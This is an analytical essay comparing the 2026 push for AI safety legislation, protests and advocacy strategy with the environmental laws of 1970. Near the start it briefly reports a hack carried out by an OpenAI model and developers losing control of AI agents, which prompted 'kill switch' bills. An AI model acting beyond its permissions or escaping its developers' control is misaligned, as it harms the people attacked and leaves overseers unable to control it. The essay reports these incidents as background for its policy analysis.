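NEPA's dates rule out Earth Day as its cause, and the dates of the AI bills make it almost as hard to credit the October walkout for them. In July, after a hack by an OpenAI model, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, though none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three senators of very different politics, John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, had introduced bills or were about to. Other senators told reporters that nothing would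 move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

Schiff explained his own reasons on 13 September, five days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026) cited warnings from AI experts and company executives, and developers losing control of AI agents. The advocacy groups' letter that week cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers. On 15 September Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their joint bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026) treated this as unusual.

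So incidents and warnings from insiders seem to have put AI on the agenda, much as an oil spill and a burning river had put pollution there. The SAFE AI Act's outline came a month after the walkout and 16 days after the data centre votes. Either could have encouraged its sponsors, but a bill of that scope probably took longer than a month to prepare.

AI safety lacks the rivalry between politicians seen in 1970. A politician like those in the 1970 payoff example, who doesn't want a strict law for its own sake, will move first only if voters reward him enough. Voters probably won't, since AI drives only 1 percent of votes. Members who want a strict law don't need the reward, which may be why the strongest bills have come from a few committed legislators.

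That could change before the presidential election of 2028. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Either party could still win voters over on AI, and members of both have noticed. Moran has argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards, and Trahan has argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to do so.

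### The appeal to 1970

The writer Erik Hoel made the most direct comparison with the Earth Day era. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a 2023 post in which he argued that the right move in 1970 was activism, not "a foolproof plan to solve climate change". He advised AI safety advocates to copy what works for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

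Hoel is half right about 1970. The people who organised Earth Day had no plan and didn't need one to make politicians nervous, but people in government did have one. Nixon's officials had proposed national air standards ten weeks before Earth Day, and Muskie's subcommittee had years of industry testimony to draw on. Hoel also picks the wrong branch of the movement to copy, the climate activists, who got no large federal law until 2022. The crowds of 1970, who worried about smog, dirty rivers and litter, got strict laws within three years.

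Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, makes a more careful case. It argues that AI safety advocates have relied on experts working slowly and out of public view, and that movements suit a technology that changes fast and unpredictably. Cathy Rogers, one of its researchers, thinks climate groups succeed by using many tactics towards one agreed goal. The studies that found protest more effective in combination with insider work support using many tactics. The 1970 record doesn't support the need for one agreed goal, because Earth Day had an effect without any beyond a cleaner environment. Rogers doubts that Hollywood writers, data centre opponents and researchers who fear extinction could agree on one aim. They may not have to, at least while the task is to make politicians pay attention.

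PauseAI has a single demand, a pause. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its American branch who used to work on environmental policy, said that a pause was already popular and that his job was to turn that support into action. The early 1970s offer a partial precedent. In 1971 most Americans favoured closing factories that kept breaking pollution laws. Congress never made shutdown the normal remedy, but it could pass deadlines that companies called impossible. Public support for a drastic step may mostly help legislators pass a strict but less drastic one.

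De Simone also said that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry. Muskie came to distrust the car companies too, but through years of hearings, and the campaigners of 1970 had little influence on his view.

Advocates working as insiders helped to get safety provisions into President Biden's 2023 executive order and the European Union's AI Act, but President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Insiders also wrote NEPA, which has lasted more than fifty years. But NEPA was a statute with duties that courts could enforce, while Biden's order lasted only as long as a president wanted it. The audits that the Trump administration now expects of AI companies rest on voluntary commitments and could also be dropped.

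### Recruiting people who don't know the jargon

*The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people outside a subculture) argues that campaigners talk mostly to each other. When Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly white men, with signs that few passers-by would have understood. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in the field.

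Earth Day's staff made the same mistake with campus activists, and corrected it by recruiting the young mothers who had written to Senator Nelson. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, similarly wants "regular people" to speak in their own towns about their children, their jobs or the data centre behind the school, and to move from those concerns to the risk of extinction.

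Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions at an advocacy group called Humans First, argues that warnings about extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest, and that AI safety advocates will never outweigh the industry's money unless they ally with constituencies that have power of their own. The United Auto Workers were the environmentalists' ally of this kind in 1970, but by 1977 they were lobbying alongside the car companies. Such allies join for their own reasons and may put their members' jobs first when regulation threatens them.

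### Leicht's objections

The writer Anton Leicht made the fullest argument against public campaigning on AI safety in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He raises several objections, and the 1970 case bears on each differently.

**Changing demands.** Leicht argues that nobody yet knows which policies will make AI safe, so the right demands keep changing, and a movement can't keep up. People join to win something specific and feel betrayed when leaders drop it. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around a fixed limit on the computing power for training a model, he says, its demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Its members also couldn't have seen whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because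 everyone can count deaths.

Earth Day avoided the first problem by making no demands that could go out of date. Congress then allowed for changing knowledge by writing the principle into the statute and leaving most of the numbers to an agency. The Clean Air Act required air quality that protected health, and officials have revised the standards as the evidence changed. The SAFE AI Act would work similarly by letting a Commerce Department centre decide what limits to put on companies' models.

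Leicht answers that vague support produces vague laws. A politician can satisfy voters who "want AI regulation" with a bill that does nothing about the most dangerous systems. The House's version of NEPA, which didn't require environmental impact statements, supports his point. Caldwell and Jackson's staff saved the law with the better text they had ready in the Senate. This is a reason to have drafters, but it doesn't show that Congress would have done better with less public concern.

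His point about measurement is harder to answer. Air monitors gave the campaigners of the 1970s a number that anybody could follow, and judges could use it to tell whether the EPA had met its deadline. AI safety has no agreed equivalent. Counting incidents is one possibility, but a company could report few incidents because it is careful or because it hides them.

Leicht expects worries about jobs, the environment and inequality to take over any popular movement, until it becomes "an everything bagel of populist commitments". The October walkout partly fits this prediction. KQED reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded Irreplaceable, and the marchers' signs included one about water use. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists stolen work, lost jobs, surveillance and climate damage as grievances, but it also quotes AI researchers on extinction.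 The walkout demanded a freeze, which people worried about extinction could also demand.

Defenders of a broad movement reply that there is little to lose. In Seismic's poll, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, so the issue may need to be joined to other causes to win support. McCoy adds that Congress will act on AI regardless, and whoever has organised will shape the result. The bills of December 2026 give this reply some support. The public had been angry mostly about data centres, but all three bills deal with dangerous models, presumably because the people who wrote them cared about that issue. Similarly, Earth Day events in 1970 ranged from litter to population growth, and Muskie's subcommittee still wrote a law about air pollution.

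Leicht's most original argument is that paid organising can discredit sincere support. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have barred states from regulating AI. He thinks senators did so because the opposition, led by figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon, looked like real grassroots anger. If wealthy AI safety donors had been paying to organise it, he argues, supporters of the ban could have dismissed all of it as bought, including the sincere part. Some people reply that votes count no matter who mobilised the voters. Leicht answers that legislators care about 5,000 activists only as a sign of what millions of others think, and that paid activists are a poor sign.

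His prediction came true in September 2026, at least on one conservative blog, where *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) attacked that month's protests in the terms he had expected. But one hostile post is weak evidence that the charge does damage, and Hawley was pressing for a vote on an AI bill that same week.

Earth Day was credible even though few protests have had a more official origin, probably because of its size and the freedom Nelson gave local groups. A rally of two dozen people has no such protection against suspicion. The Ford Foundation's trouble with Congress over its grants suggests that donors do attract suspicion.

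**Guilt by association.** Leicht also worries that journalists and politicians will blame expert groups for whatever protesters do. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public message board. PauseAI condemned the attack. Rogers accepts that violence can bring down a whole movement, but she thinks confrontation short of violence can help. She cites Insulate Britain, which annoyed the public by blocking roads but raised the profile of home insulation, and this helped moderate groups make progress. The Clean Air Act can't settle whether such confrontation helps or hurts other groups, because the campaign for it had nothing more radical than Ralph Nader's group and its book.

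Leicht recommends narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, instead of a broad movement. His example is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Groups like that are harder to capture and less likely to embarrass anyone else. The nearest parallels around 1970 are the environmental law groups, which were small and focused, and became powerful after Congress passed laws they could enforce. They didn't create the broad concern that moved Nixon, and a collection of youth groups, artists and unions might not create similar concern about AI.

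### Staying bipartisan

In *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, published by AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger draws lessons for AI safety from how environmentalism became partisan. He thinks the AI safety movement resembles environmentalism in the 1960s, with a public that is uncertain but sympathetic. His main advice is to make alliances in both parties, and to keep seeking allies in the less friendly one after a divide appears. He also recommends avoiding positions on unrelated subjects, working on local issues, and never proposing a badly designed bill, since a defeat helps opponents organise.

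Campaigners need support from both parties, partly because of the vote counts in Congress. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes even more. Neither party will have that many members. Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the 1972 water law only because many Republicans voted against him.

It is less clear that campaigners can bring about bipartisan support. Republican support in 1970 came from Nixon's fear of losing votes and from senators like Howard Baker, who wanted a strict law. Environmental groups had not recruited either man. Heninger's claim that activists' choices caused the later partisan split is also the weakest part of his history. His advice may still be sound, simply because campaigners give up little by following it.

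Irreplaceable doesn't seem to be following it. Its partners in the walkout included the Women's March, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, and Schools Drop ICE, which campaigns on immigration enforcement. A Republican who wants AI under human control might well not join. The groups behind the Senate letter are more politically mixed. Both the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen, the consumer group that Nader founded, signed it.

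His advice about local issues has the best recent evidence. Data centres are a very local issue, and Republican and Democratic areas voted against them at similar rates.

### Harm that people can see

Christopher Schroeder's account of the self-interested voter depends on harm that people could see or feel, such as smog that stung their eyes or smoke over a steel town. The main risks that AI safety campaigners describe haven't happened yet. Schroeder argues that climate bills failed because people didn't expect the danger in their own lifetimes, and this explanation could apply to AI too. It may apply less, though, since some researchers at AI companies have said publicly that they expect the danger within a decade.

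Data centres are the visible part of AI, and towns can be stricter with them than they were with steel mills. Officials in Gary, Indiana, left U.S. Steel alone because they feared losing its jobs. Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as buildings where "nobody actually works". A town that turns one away gives up tax revenue but few permanent jobs. But Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, points out that some places still want the investment, and companies can build there instead.

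A local ban also doesn't limit what a model can do, so it could improve safety only through national politics. Data centre bans and state AI laws could push AI companies towards accepting one federal rule, as state exhaust rules pushed the car makers, and Schiff says the biggest AI companies already want regulation. But the car makers got preemption in 1967 along with weak limits, and strict limits came only three years later.

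The weak federal act of 1967 didn't shut out the stronger law of 1970, and its failure and approaching expiry helped to bring that law about. So campaigners need not fear a weak first law as much as Hashim does, provided that it expires or leaves the states free to act, and that they can wait three years for a stronger one, though many don't think they have that long.

### How much time the movement had

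*Silent Spring* came out eight years before the Clean Air Act Amendments, and Caldwell's first article on environmental policy appeared six years before NEPA. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, is encouraged by how quickly the campaign against the slave trade changed public opinion, but Parliament took twenty years to ban the trade after the campaign's main committee formed in 1787.

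The salience of environmental issues rose tenfold in about two years, and Muskie's clean air bill went from a modest revision to a radical one in six months. Both changes followed years of rising concern, hearings and failed bills. AI policy already has some of that groundwork in the polls, the bills and the state laws, but it is unclear whether it has enough.

The SAFE AI Act's timetable shows how missing groundwork delays regulation. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. In 1970 Congress could demand national air quality standards within four months because HEW had already written criteria for the main pollutants. Nobody has written comparable official criteria for dangerous AI models.

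### Public work, drafting and lawsuits

The 1970 case can help campaigners make some choices about where to spend their limited time. But each lesson depends on both what happened then and whether AI politics will work the same way, and the second judgment always rests partly on analogy.

There is good evidence that broad public concern helped start the 1970 environmental laws, but only weak evidence that marches produced that concern. Current polls on AI show directly that support for regulation is wide but few people treat it as a priority, so campaigns would do best to work on making it a higher priority. The idea that this would lead to a law rests on analogy with 1970. That analogy is risky because the AI industry has election money that the car makers lacked, and members of Congress now fear their own party's activists more than they did then.

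If the analogy holds, a public campaign should be broad and locally run, and it should not insist on policy details. For example, it could ask for binding safety rules set by the government and leave the specific limits to the people drafting the bill. It should also be ready for the next serious incident. Press coverage made the Cuyahoga fire matter in 1969, and in 2026 a hack and a resignation moved Congress more than any rally did.

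The historical evidence is strongest for drafting, because we know who wrote the main clauses. Drafting also carries over to AI more directly than public campaigning, since Congress still makes laws in much the same way and members are already writing AI bills. A few dozen capable people could do useful work on these bills now. They could supply the missing criteria for dangerous models, look for places where "may" should be "shall", and find a Republican to take the role Baker had in 1970. The analogy is weakest on the content of the laws, because Muskie's staff were regulating cars and factories, and engineers already knew how to measure their emissions.

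The main danger is that good bills get drafted before voters care about the issue. Congress ignored the good ideas of Caldwell and Murray's allies for years, and a well-written AI bill could sit in committee just as long if voters don't care. Someone who can draft legislation should probably do so, and hope that others are getting voters to care.

**Lawsuits.** The order of events in 1970 is clear evidence that litigation mattered most after the laws passed. There is not yet a federal law on advanced AI to enforce. Lawyers can still bring cases under existing law, as the opponents of the Storm King power plant did in 1965. Persily thinks ordinary liability law could deal with some specific harms from AI but would be inadequate for the risk of extinction, since nobody could sue afterwards.

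The more useful job for lawyers now may be to get enforcement into the bills. The Clean Air Act's citizen suit provision let people go to court over a missed deadline, before anyone had been hurt. The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, concern harm that a model has already done. The advocacy groups' letter to the Senate doesn't list a citizen suit provision among its minimum terms. Judging by the Clean Air Act's record, it should, though that too is an argument from analogy. Such suits might also cause delays, as NEPA lawsuits did for public projects.
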